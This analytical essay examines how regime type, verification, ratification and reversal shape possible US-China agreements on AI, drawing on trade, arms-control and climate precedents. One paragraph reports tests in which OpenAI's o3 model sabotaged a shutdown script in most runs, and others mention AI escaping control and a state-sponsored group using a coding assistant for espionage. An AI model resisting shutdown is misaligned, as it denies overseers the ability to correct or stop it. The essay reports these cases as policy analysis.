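New York can fine an AI developer that hides a serious accident. If China promised to report such accidents too, outsiders would have more trouble finding out whether its laboratories did. Differences like this lead many analysts to expect an authoritarian government, one that voters cannot remove in a competitive election, to bargain differently from a democratic one. The usual argument has three premises:

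1. An authoritarian leader needs fewer people's consent and so has a wider win-set.
2. A wide win-set makes agreement easier, but the leader cannot convincingly say that opponents at home rule out a concession.
3. A leader who faces few checks can easily break a promise.

A narrow win-set does not necessarily make an agreement harder for a leader to break. Xi Jinping might need his generals' consent to an agreement, which would narrow his win-set, and still be able to break it later with little harm to himself.

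### Whose consent a dictator needs

Dictatorships have veto players too. In *Vetoing Co-operation*, Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007) point out that a dictator may depend on the army or the ruling party to stay in power and carry out policy. If such a group could have blocked an agreement but did not, they count the group as having ratified it. Across 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, they found that countries with more veto players signed fewer trade agreements. Democracies usually have more veto players, so the claim about consent is right on average.

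But a leader who decides alone may still accept only a narrow range of deals. Suppose State B's ruler needs nobody's permission but will accept only 60 to 80 on the invented scale. If State A's legislature accepts nothing above 50, the two states cannot reach a deal.

### Why democracies sign more trade agreements

Dictatorships have signed fewer trade agreements than democracies, even though their leaders need the consent of fewer people at home. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) estimates how likely a pair of countries was, in a given year, to enter an agreement that lowered trade barriers between its members. It uses 223,568 observations from 1951 to 1992, each covering one pair in one year, and allows for distance, alliances, the size of the economies and other influences. The probability was 0.57 percent for two highly democratic countries, 0.28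 percent for a democracy and an autocracy, and 0.13 percent for two autocracies.

They argue that when prices rise, voters cannot tell whether the cause is a shock to the world economy or a leader who has protected a favoured industry from imports. Voters may then throw out a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement helps such a leader because foreign partners will complain loudly if the government breaks it, and voters are more likely to hear the complaint than to notice a change in tariffs. Dictators have less to fear from voters, so they gain less from this reassurance.

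Mansfield and Milner (2010), in *Regime Type, Veto Points, and Preferential Trading Arrangements*, separated a leader's incentive to sign from the difficulty of getting consent. In data from 1950 to 2005, a democracy was about 50 percent more likely than an autocracy to ratify a trade agreement with a given partner, and a country with few veto players was about 40 percent more likely to do so than one with many. This suggests that democratic leaders want trade agreements more but have a harder time getting them through. Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, found that veto players often let an agreement pass but influence its contents.

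The explanation only partly fits AI. It assumes that leaders want more protection for industry than the typical voter does, and there is a rough parallel in the United States, where most people think AI is moving too fast and the president wants to keep the lead. But voters would have trouble judging a foreign complaint about AI. When the European Union objects to an American tariff, importers can confirm that the tariff exists. Few Americans could check a Chinese accusation that an American laboratory had carried out a forbidden training run, and many would assume that China was lying.

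Later research also makes the democratic advantage look less general. *Political Regimes and International Trade* (Dai, 2002) challenged an earlier version of the theory by showing that two democracies will not necessarily agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would; the result depends on what the decision makers want. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1816 to 2023 and found that democracies joined more international organisations overall. The link appeared around the 1940s and 1950s and again from the 1970s to the 1990s, but generally not after 2000.

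In *What Drives International Cooperation?*, Tarlea and Weiler (2025) examined 1,567 documents from the World Trade Organization's failed Doha Round. Democracies were more likely than other governments to take joint positions only with countries they traded with heavily, including authoritarian ones. Tarlea and Weiler think lobbying by exporters is the likely reason. American AI developers sell almost nothing in China, so they don't have this reason to lobby for a deal.

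### Claiming tied hands without proof

Putnam thought an entrenched dictatorship's diplomats would be less able than a democracy's to claim credibly that domestic pressure ruled out a bad deal. This is probably true of China even if its win-set is narrow. A Chinese negotiator who says the army will never accept foreign inspectors may be telling the truth but has no recorded vote to prove it, whereas Bessent could show his counterparts a letter signed by seventeen senators.

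China's negotiators also have the advantage of time. Trump must leave office in January 2029, while Xi has no fixed departure date. An American president who wants an agreement as a legacy may concede more as the end of the term approaches.

### Do authoritarian governments break more promises?

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) explains how a lack of checks can hurt a ruler. Potential supporters will doubt a leader's promise of reward if nothing can make the leader keep it after winning power. A leader constrained by a constitution can therefore recruit supporters more easily. Myerson was writing about promises to supporters at home, but a foreign government has similar grounds for doubt.

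Evidence on treaties gives the argument less support than one might expect. Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, sorted authoritarian regimes into types and found that most of them seem to have the kind of constraints that make democracies comply with treaties. The exception was "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. China may have moved towards bossism under Xi. Its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. How far China has moved in that direction matters more to whether it would comply with an agreement than the fact that it is not a democracy.

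Compliance rates are hard to compare because governments choose which treaties to join. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) argue in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* that democratic leaders expect to be punished at home for breaking a legally binding environmental treaty and may avoid joining one for that reason. If so, the democracies that join are mostly those that expected to comply, and their good record is a poor guide to how other democracies would have behaved.

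Democracies do not always have the better record of keeping international agreements. They have been less likely than other governments to follow the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting payments for imports. Between 1980 and 2003, democracies that elect legislators from single-member districts, as the United States does, broke world trade rules more often than those with proportional representation. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to break their military alliance commitments, but Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that they were less reliable allies when war came.

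These findings concern actions everyone can see, such as a new tariff or an ally staying out of a war, so they apply poorly to secret AI work. They are a better guide to open commitments, such as whether a government sets up an incident channel. Schmid argues in a conference abstract, *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, that nobody has systematically studied whether autocracies comply less than democracies. Schmid plans to ask 2,000 officials in ten countries about hypothetical treaties, and expects democratic and authoritarian officials to agree most on technical subjects. If Schmid is right, incident reporting would be a good subject for early negotiations.

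### Who can see a breach

An American company's breach can come to light through a report required by state law, documents a plaintiff obtains in court, or employees who talk to journalists. Companies also disclose embarrassing incidents themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and that roughly four of the intrusions had succeeded. A Chinese company that published such a report about its own government would be taking a serious risk.

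American openness does much less to expose violations in classified work. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins the next year, but CIA officers kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that they should have destroyed, which a Senate committee revealed in 1975. In AI, five years would be a very long time for a violation to go undiscovered. A forbidden system inside the NSA would be about as hard for Beijing to detect as one inside the Chinese army would be for Washington.

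The Chinese government has better tools than the US government for monitoring its own companies. As Sheehan describes, Chinese regulators have extended their system of mandatory registration and testing to companion chatbots and, increasingly, to AI agents. But China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without registering it. The government can also keep secret whatever regulators find.

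### Would China sign and cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them. In this view, American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. The article adds that China is behind in some areas and would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. It also says inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. The article discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote its section on inspection. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise instead.

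Whether a limit is worth accepting depends on the possible gain and loss as well as the chance of cheating. Let G be what the United States gains if both countries keep the limit, L what it loses if China secretly breaks it, and q the chance that China does. The limit is worth accepting if (1 − q) × G is larger than q × L. If L is four times G, for example, the chance of cheating must be below one in five. Dodge and Hochberg treat cheating as nearly certain, which would rule out almost any limit with a substantial L, but not the measures Senator Banks favours, which are worth having even if China cheats.

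The historical precedents cited against authoritarian governments don't show that dictatorship is the problem. Germany began to evade the Versailles Treaty in the 1920s, when it was a democracy. The *Manchester Guardian* and a member of parliament exposed the army's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1926, but rearmament continued, and a court later sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison over an article about the hidden air force. The Soviet Union is a better example, because it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention banning such weapons, which has no inspections. Yet the same government destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did have inspections.

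China's record on arms control agreements is mixed. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but within a few years a state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for enriching uranium. China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants since the late 1990s. It signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 but, like the United States, never ratified it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a small secret test in 2020, which China denied.

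China's negotiating record is some of the best evidence against the claim that it signs agreements freely because it expects to cheat. A government that planned to cheat on everything would have little reason to haggle over terms, but China bargained hard over inspections under the test ban. In Seoul in 2024, it declined to endorse even a non-binding text on military AI that about sixty countries supported.

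Beijing also has its own reasons to want safe AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The tests were contrived, but a system that escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party as well as the United States. That risk gives China a reason to test its models, but a weaker reason to accept a limit on their capabilities, since Chinese leaders might believe they could build a more powerful system safely.

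American negotiators cannot observe such beliefs directly, but Sheehan notes that technical talks often make clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. Serious thought is evidence that officials understand the danger, though not that they are willing to act on it. Still, officials who cannot explain how they would test for a risk are unlikely to be reducing it.

China can reply that the United States is unreliable too. As Fairley and colleagues point out, the United States has left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other side learns of it and can respond. But a Chinese laboratory that had slowed its research for two years before an American withdrawal could not get that time back.

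### Unwilling or unable: local enforcement in China

Chinese breaches of an agreement are not always the central government's choice. Chinese officials said they had not known about a Chinese company's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan's nuclear program. The Clinton administration found too little evidence to impose sanctions and accepted a new promise instead. China then tightened its export rules.

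Local governments are the most likely source of breaches that Beijing did not order. Their leaders win promotion by producing growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a profitable polluter or a promising AI company. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into monitoring equipment to lower its readings, and a court jailed them in 2017. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams.

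AI gives local officials similar temptations. The province of Anhui has backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a local champion, and Guizhou has built its growth plans around data centres. Local officials could help a favoured laboratory write its safety assessment, or delay an inspection until the laboratory had moved its chips. Companies could also capture their regulators, especially when national leaders want the companies to succeed.

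A company can also deceive all the authorities that oversee it. Independent researchers found in 2023 that the shopping app of Pinduoduo, a Chinese retailer, exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. An AI laboratory might evade a limit on computing power by training several models that each fall just below it and then combining them.

Beijing's response when outsiders expose a breach can indicate whether it was unwilling or unable to comply. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising although the Montreal Protocol had banned its production. They traced about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, where factories had used the gas to make insulating foam. The government raided factories and emissions soon fell sharply, which suggests that it had failed to control the factories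 rather than planned to cheat. But Beijing had little to lose by closing foam factories, and it might react differently if the offender were its best AI laboratory.

China's leaders can stop a large company when they want to. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. If a famous laboratory openly broke an AI limit for months, the government could not convincingly claim that it had been unable to stop it.

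Threats and incentives may change an unwilling government's mind, but a government that cannot see what its provinces are doing needs inspectors, equipment and training instead. China's civil nuclear industry is an encouraging model. Its safety regulators are competent, though not independent of the party, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of the country's civilian plants. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise ask China for skilled testers whose work foreigners can check, rather than an independent regulator, which its political system will not produce.

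### What each side would need from the other

| Who doubts | The doubt | What the other side could offer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Local officials may shield a laboratory | Inspection teams from Beijing, with foreign observers |
| United States | Beijing may find a breach and hide it | Registration of models that laboratories use only internally, and outside counts of chips in civilian data centres |
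| China | The next president may withdraw | Approval by both houses of Congress, and a year's notice before withdrawal |
| China | Washington may be unable to make companies comply | A law that requires testing and incident reports |
| China | American agencies may do secretly what companies may not | A declaration covering government systems, from an official who must answer to Congress |

Accepting outside checks could benefit China most, because other countries trust it less. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, found a similar pattern with investment treaties, which limit a government's power to seize foreigners' property. The treaties improved conditions for investors more in autocracies than in democracies, and did more to help autocratic leaders stay in power than democratic ones. Xi would need a comparable reward for letting in observers. More chips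 may not be enough, since Beijing has shown little interest in the ones on offer.

The two governments could also exchange these assurances in stages, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. China might let outsiders count the chips in one province's civilian data centres once Congress had passed a reporting law. If the count matched Chinese records, Congress could then vote on a longer agreement with a notice period, and China could open a second province.

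## How AI commitments fail or are reversed at home

A staged exchange of assurances between China and the United States could break down in several ways. Congress might vote down the longer agreement. A Chinese province might never send its chip counts to Beijing. Either government might decide that it would gain by cheating, or the next American president might cancel the arrangement. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another, though news reports tend to describe them all as a country breaking its word.

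### Four kinds of failure

Putnam distinguishes two kinds of broken promise. In voluntary defection, a government breaks an agreement because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, it fails to keep an agreement because it could not get or hold consent at home. Because Putnam defines ratification broadly, this includes both a legislature rejecting an agreement and a ministry failing to act on one that was approved. Reversal by a new government fits neither kind well, because the new leader breaks the agreement willingly but the leader who made it may have meant to keep it.

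| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary defection | The government that made the promise breaks it because breaking it pays | The Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972 |
| Failed ratification | A body whose consent the agreement needs refuses it | The US Senate's vote on the nuclear test ban treaty, 1999 |
| Failed implementation | Leaders accept the agreement, but ministries, companies or local officials do not carry it out | Japan's promise to limit textile exports, 1969 |
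| Reversal | A new government cancels what its predecessor accepted | US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, 2018 |

In the textile case, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised President Richard Nixon that Japan would restrict its exports. Japan's trade ministry and textile companies resisted, and the quarrel lasted until 1971. Fear of such a failure can also prevent a deal. According to Putnam, German officials doubted in 1985–87 that President Ronald Reagan could get budget deficit cuts through Congress, however sincerely he promised them, and their doubts held up economic cooperation among the Western powers.

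Outsiders often cannot tell whether a defection is voluntary or involuntary, and Putnam warns that a negotiator may pass off the first as the second. If China sent no warning about an escaped model and its diplomats blamed a slow security ministry, Washington would have trouble disproving the claim.

### The test ban vote of 1999

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, declined to hold hearings for two years, while Democrats campaigned for a vote. At the end of September 1999, the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold one within days. The Democrats accepted and then discovered how few votes they had. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had spent months quietly collecting Republican promises to vote no.

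The administration tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting a delay. But cancelling the scheduled vote required every senator's consent, and a few opponents of the treaty refused. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, which left it 19 votes short.

This was a failed ratification, since Clinton wanted to keep the promise but could not. The United States, which had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, did not resume after the vote, and the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations kept growing. But the treaty has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States.

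### Why leaders sign agreements that fail

Putnam points out in a footnote that if negotiators knew exactly what would pass at home, they would never submit an agreement that was going to lose. Ratification can therefore fail only if negotiators are uncertain about what will pass.

*Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) begins with the Turkish parliament's vote on 1 March 2003 to reject an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops cross Turkey to attack Iraq from the north. The rejection surprised both governments. Ships carrying 35,000 of the soldiers were already waiting off the coast. Three weeks earlier, parliament had approved work on Turkish ports and airfields for the deployment, which led both governments to expect that it would approve the troops too.

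In Kibris's model, two leaders bargain over where to set a policy along a line, and each prefers results closer to a personal ideal. One leader can count on support at home. The other needs the votes of another group, such as an opposition party, but does not know what that group wants. The group can tell the leader before the bargaining starts, which might remove the uncertainty.

The leader remains unsure what the legislature will accept because legislators gain by sounding hard to please. On the invented scale, a legislature in State A that would accept 58 does better by claiming that it will go no higher than 45, since the leader may then bring home a deal nearer to what the legislature wants. The leader knows this and discounts the claim. Kibris shows that under certain assumptions such talk conveys no information. In the model, talking therefore does not lower the risk of failure, though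 an uncertain leader may still succeed.

Suppose State A's leader knows only that the legislature's ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 60. A deal at 47.5 fails whenever the ceiling is below 47.5, which is 37.5 percent of the time. A deal at 45 fails 25 percent of the time. The leader cannot get a safer deal, because State B accepts nothing below 45.

State B has little reason to offer the safest deal. It gains nothing from a deal at its floor of 45, so the table lists its gain as the deal's distance above 45 and counts a rejected deal as zero.

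| Deal | Chance that it fails | State B's gain if it passes | State B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 47.5 | 37.5% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 52.5 | 62.5% | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 55 | 75% | 10 | 2.5 |

State B does best on average by seeking a deal at 52.5, even though that deal will probably fail. A foreign government is therefore not necessarily foolish or acting in bad faith when it presses for terms that it expects its partner's legislature to reject. It would be more careful if a public rejection harmed it, as the Turkish vote harmed the Americans by forcing them to change their war plans at the last minute.

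Kibris also finds that a legislature more hawkish than its leader prefers the leader to be cautious, because a leader who fears losing the vote at home will hold out for terms that the hawks might accept. In other settings, a cautious negotiator usually gets worse terms because the other side can exploit the fear of failure.

The model explains Clinton's signature in 1996 better than the vote in 1999. By the last week before the vote, everyone in Washington knew that the treaty would lose. Uncertainty had led the Democrats to accept Lott's timetable, and Senate procedure then kept them from backing out. Elections are another source of uncertainty, which Milner and Rosendorff studied in an article that Kibris discusses. If a president had signed an AI treaty in September 2026, the November elections would have changed the Senate that had to approve it.

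If Kibris is right, the letters senators write about the AI talks are a poor guide to how they would vote. Bessent would learn more from a vote to fund staff for the incident channel, because a senator who opposed the channel would be reluctant to pay for it.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama treated the deal as a political commitment and did not ask for the Senate's consent. Congress had given itself a chance to disapprove the deal, and in September 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The deal went ahead although most of the Senate opposed it.

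President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was withdrawing from the Iran nuclear deal. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The deal had no withdrawal clause and so no notice period, but the administration gave companies 90 or 180 days, depending on the sanctions involved, to wind up their business with Iran.

Weak support for the deal in 2015 had made this reversal easier. If Obama had needed the Senate's consent, the deal would have failed at once. He avoided that vote, but the United States stayed in the agreement for less than three years. Voters had little reason to punish Trump for breaking a promise that Obama had made and Trump had campaigned against.

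The other parties stayed in the deal, and Iran kept to the main limits for about a year before it began to exceed them in steps. European governments tried to preserve some trade with Iran, but most large companies preferred to keep their American business. The United Nations reimposed its own sanctions in September 2025, and little of the deal then remained.

### The AI record, 2024 to 2026

No national legislature seems to have voted down an international agreement on AI. The nearest case is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024 but the United States had not ratified by October 2026. There is no public evidence of voluntary defection by the United States or China, but their commitments have required so little that they would have been hard to break. Most of the commitments that have been lost ended with the change of government in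 Washington in January 2025.

#### The Geneva channel

The US-China talks of May 2024 in Geneva had no second round before Biden left office, and the Trump administration did not continue them. The State Department's post of special envoy for emerging technology, whose acting holder had helped lead the American delegation, disappeared in the same transition. According to Asia Society, the channel ended mainly because both governments had staffed it with generalist diplomats and, on the American side, National Security Council officials, without involving any institution that had technical skill and authority over frontier models. Singer, however, writes that the Americans did bring technical experts and that only the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists.

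The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Asia Society names the leaders of the delegations and a diplomat can lead a team of engineers. But they suggest different remedies. If Asia Society is right, a channel run by permanent testing bodies would have had a better chance of surviving. If Singer is right, the problem was that the Chinese had come to talk about export controls, which better American staffing would not have changed. A new administration hostile to its predecessor's AI policy might also have dropped the talks whoever attended.

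The end of the earlier US-China channel was an unannounced reversal. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons survived, at least on paper. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 has a similar weakness, since it depends heavily on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Asia Society expects coordinating other agencies to stretch his small staff, and a new president would probably appoint a new Treasury Secretary.

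#### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025 and issued a replacement three days later, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest.

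Revoking Biden's executive order reversed domestic policy, so it broke no promise to another country. But it shows the danger of relying on an executive order to carry out an international promise. If Biden had assured Beijing that American laboratories would report their training runs, then on the new president's first day the United States would have lost its means of keeping that assurance. The government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlived the order.

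#### The Paris summit

Three weeks after the revocation, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration of an AI summit in Paris. According to China Focus, 61 countries and blocs signed, including China. Neither refusal fits any of the four kinds of failure, because neither government had promised to sign. The American refusal followed a change of government, but Britain's Labour government had already been in office for seven months. It said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

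The United States, Britain and China all endorsed a statement on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, and none of them formally renounced it.

#### The safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June. In December the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China Focus argues that the change in wording was substantive, because "safety" implies a risk that countries share while "security" implies an advantage over rivals.

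The change was probably smaller than the new names suggest, since CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities. But its remit moved towards national security, including assessments of Chinese models. This was a partial reversal for the United States, which kept the staff's expertise and the links with developers. Britain's government had revised its policy without breaking any duty to the network. A foreign partner would find either change harder to protest than a withdrawal, because both countries remained members.

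#### Declarations on military AI

Summits on responsible military AI have produced three non-binding texts. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, compared support for the texts and counted 40 endorsements of the latest. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, includes a later list of 45.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
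| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Declining to endorse a new text does not break an earlier one, so these cases are changes of position rather than defections. The United States changed its position after a new administration took office. China changed its position earlier, with Xi in power throughout, so a change of government cannot explain both.

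The American change may also have affected other countries. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only about a third of the countries attending agreed to the text on the day, and that some hesitated because of tension between Washington and its European allies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

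The Hague text remains in place, and interest in the subject continued. Nine months after both governments stayed out of the Spanish declaration, Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Refusing a multilateral text is therefore weak evidence that a government rejects everything in it.

#### What lasted best

Unofficial research contacts survived the transition better than official ones. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of a dialogue on AI since 2019, and in January 2026 they updated a shared glossary of AI terms for national security. China Focus attributes the durability of such contacts partly to money from private foundations, which a new president cannot cut off. But their independence from government also limits their influence. For example, there is no procedure for bringing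 the glossary's definitions into the work of the US standards agency.

### What protection costs

Most of the ways governments can make a commitment harder to reverse also change the chance of reaching one. The table illustrates this with invented shifts of two or three points on the scale. It assumes that the two leaders settle on the safest deal State B will accept, at its floor.

| Arrangement | Legislature's ceiling in A | B's floor | Chance that the deal fails |
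|---|---|---|---|
| A's leader acts alone | No vote | 45 | 0% |
| Duties in domestic law | 40 to 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Law, plus a stake for agencies and companies | 42 to 62 | 45 | 15% |
| Law, plus a long notice period | 38 to 58 | 45 | 35% |
| Law, with State B delivering first | 40 to 60 | 48 | 40% |

#### Duties in domestic law

A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon, but repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress. In the table, a law has a 25 percent risk of failing to pass. If a law would last once passed, it is more likely than a leader's deal to produce a lasting commitment only when the risk of a successor canceling the deal is above 25 percent. For an agreement that the other party hates, that risk is well above 25 percent.

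A statute would protect only part of an agreement with China. It could require American developers to keep testing their models and reporting accidents to American officials after a president had closed the channel to Beijing. But even if the law required the government to share those reports with China, a president could probably stop sharing them by citing national security.

#### A stake for agencies and companies

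An agency with staff and a budget for a task has reason to defend it, as does a company that earns money from an agreement. Giving them a stake is the one protection in the table that also makes ratification easier, but it costs money, and an agency that runs a channel can obstruct it.

A commercial stake may also be too small to protect an agreement. After the Iran deal, Boeing agreed to sell Iran 80 airliners with a list price of about $16.6 billion. Trump withdrew from the deal anyway, which ended the sale. Most American companies had no comparable business in Iran, because other US sanctions still kept them out. The commercial stake in the AI dialogue is even smaller, since American developers sell almost nothing in China.

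#### Notice before exit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight agreements on arms control and the environment. None set out conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been met. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member may leave. Several let a country withdraw after "extraordinary events" that it identifies itself, so having to give reasons restrains it very little.

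Finke proposes a five-year agreement to limit the computing power used in training and would let members withdraw with four months' notice. A country outside the agreement might begin building a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider caught up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

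A four-month notice period would do little to stop a new government from leaving an agreement. A president who took office in January and gave notice at once would be out in May. The Paris climate agreement offered stronger protection at first. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal then took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and Biden soon rejoined. When Trump gave notice again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so leaving took only a year.

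The delay kept the United States in the climate agreement without making it cut emissions, and Trump's officials spent those years loosening the domestic rules. A notice period protects against sudden departure, but it cannot ensure that a government carries out the agreement in the meantime. It also makes signing harder. Finke expects governments to want an exit because their view of AI's risks may change quickly, and warns that a government with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement.

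#### Benefits that arrive early

If an agreement helps people before the next election, a successor who cancels it has to take something away from them. But a country that has already received everything it wanted loses little by leaving. After the 1978 Bonn summit, the Germans and Japanese enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. Putnam thinks Carter's temptation to renege should have been overpowering, yet almost nobody in the administration dismissed the pledge. He attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that breaking it would have caused.

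A government that has to deliver before the other side does takes a risk and may want better terms in return. In the table, this demand raises State B's floor by three points and the chance of failure from 25 to 40 percent. If the early benefits also raised the legislature's ceiling by three points, the two effects would cancel out.

Benefits that arrive early and stop when a country leaves avoid part of the problem. Warnings about AI incidents work this way, because each one is useful on arrival and a government that closes the channel receives no more. Washington could begin by telling Beijing about a flaw that an AI model had found in software both countries use. It would lose little if Beijing sent nothing back, unless an American intelligence agency had hoped to exploit the flaw.

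## Foreign pressure and cross-border coalitions in domestic AI debates

If Washington warned Beijing about a software flaw, the warning might also persuade a doubtful Chinese official that the incident channel was worth keeping, which would enlarge China's win-set. This is an example of what Putnam calls reverberation, in which foreign pressure or events raise or lower domestic support for an agreement.

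### When foreign pressure persuades and when it backfires

Reverberation changes what people at home want or believe, while side payments and coercion can win their consent without changing either. Suppose a treaty on AI incidents comes before the US Senate. If China offers a side payment by promising to buy more soybeans, a senator from Iowa may vote for the treaty even though she considers it useless. If China threatens to stop exporting rare earths, she may vote for it under coercion. But if Chinese test results convince her that AI models can escape and that the treaty would help, reverberation has changed her opinion.

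Putnam gives two reasons why foreign pressure can influence people who care only about their own interests. They may fear that offending foreigners will hurt them in the long run, especially if they run a multinational company or bank. This is close to coercion, though nobody has to make a threat. They may also be unsure which policy is best, and then a message from abroad can persuade them. One reluctant German official came to support the Bonn stimulus because even the cautious Bank for International Settlements backed it.

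Putnam expected persuasion to work best between countries with close relations, and more often on economic than on military issues. A backlash is more likely when the public sees the source as an adversary. China and the United States are therefore badly placed to persuade each other's publics about AI. Putnam thought backlash was rarer than persuasion, but mainly because governments keep quiet when they expect it.

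Private groups can also carry a message across borders. A transnational coalition consists of groups in different countries that work for the same policy, such as American and Chinese scientists who want to ban AI models that copy themselves. Putnam's model mostly leaves out such coalitions. He conceded that this omission is most misleading when an issue attracts little public attention and governments negotiate over it often.

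Support for a policy can get louder without anyone changing their mind. Dieter Hiss, who helped to prepare the Bonn summit for Germany, wrote that summits matter only if they "mobilize and/or change public opinion", which are two different effects. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators already want to be tougher on China and give 40 percent of the speeches on the subject. After a foreign shock, the same 40 give 70 percent of the speeches. Policy may change anyway, because undecided colleagues and journalists now hear mostly from one side.

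### DeepSeek and the accusations of copying

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Senator Josh Hawley soon proposed banning AI trade and joint research with China, and House members from both parties proposed keeping DeepSeek off government devices.

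DeepSeek's release made the American lead in AI look easier to lose, although the company was not trying to influence any negotiation. Anyone who wanted to keep that lead then had a new reason to oppose limits on American laboratories.

Many of those who reacted most strongly to DeepSeek's release had already wanted a tougher policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, addressed to Trump on the day after the inauguration, almost a week before the market fell. Its message was "America Must Win the AI War". The Biden administration had also been restricting chip sales to China since 2022. DeepSeek clearly gave people like Wang a larger audience, but it is harder to say how many minds it changed, because no published survey seems to have measured the same Americans'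 views on an AI agreement before and after the release.

The release could also support the opposite conclusion. China Focus argues that neither country can keep a lasting monopoly on advanced AI, and that as their abilities converge, both countries face the same technical risks and gain more from studying those risks together. This argument had much less influence in Congress.

In February 2026 OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of theft, telling the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek and others were copying American models through "distillation attacks". In written testimony to the committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood explained that a developer using this method opens fraudulent accounts, asks an American model huge numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers.

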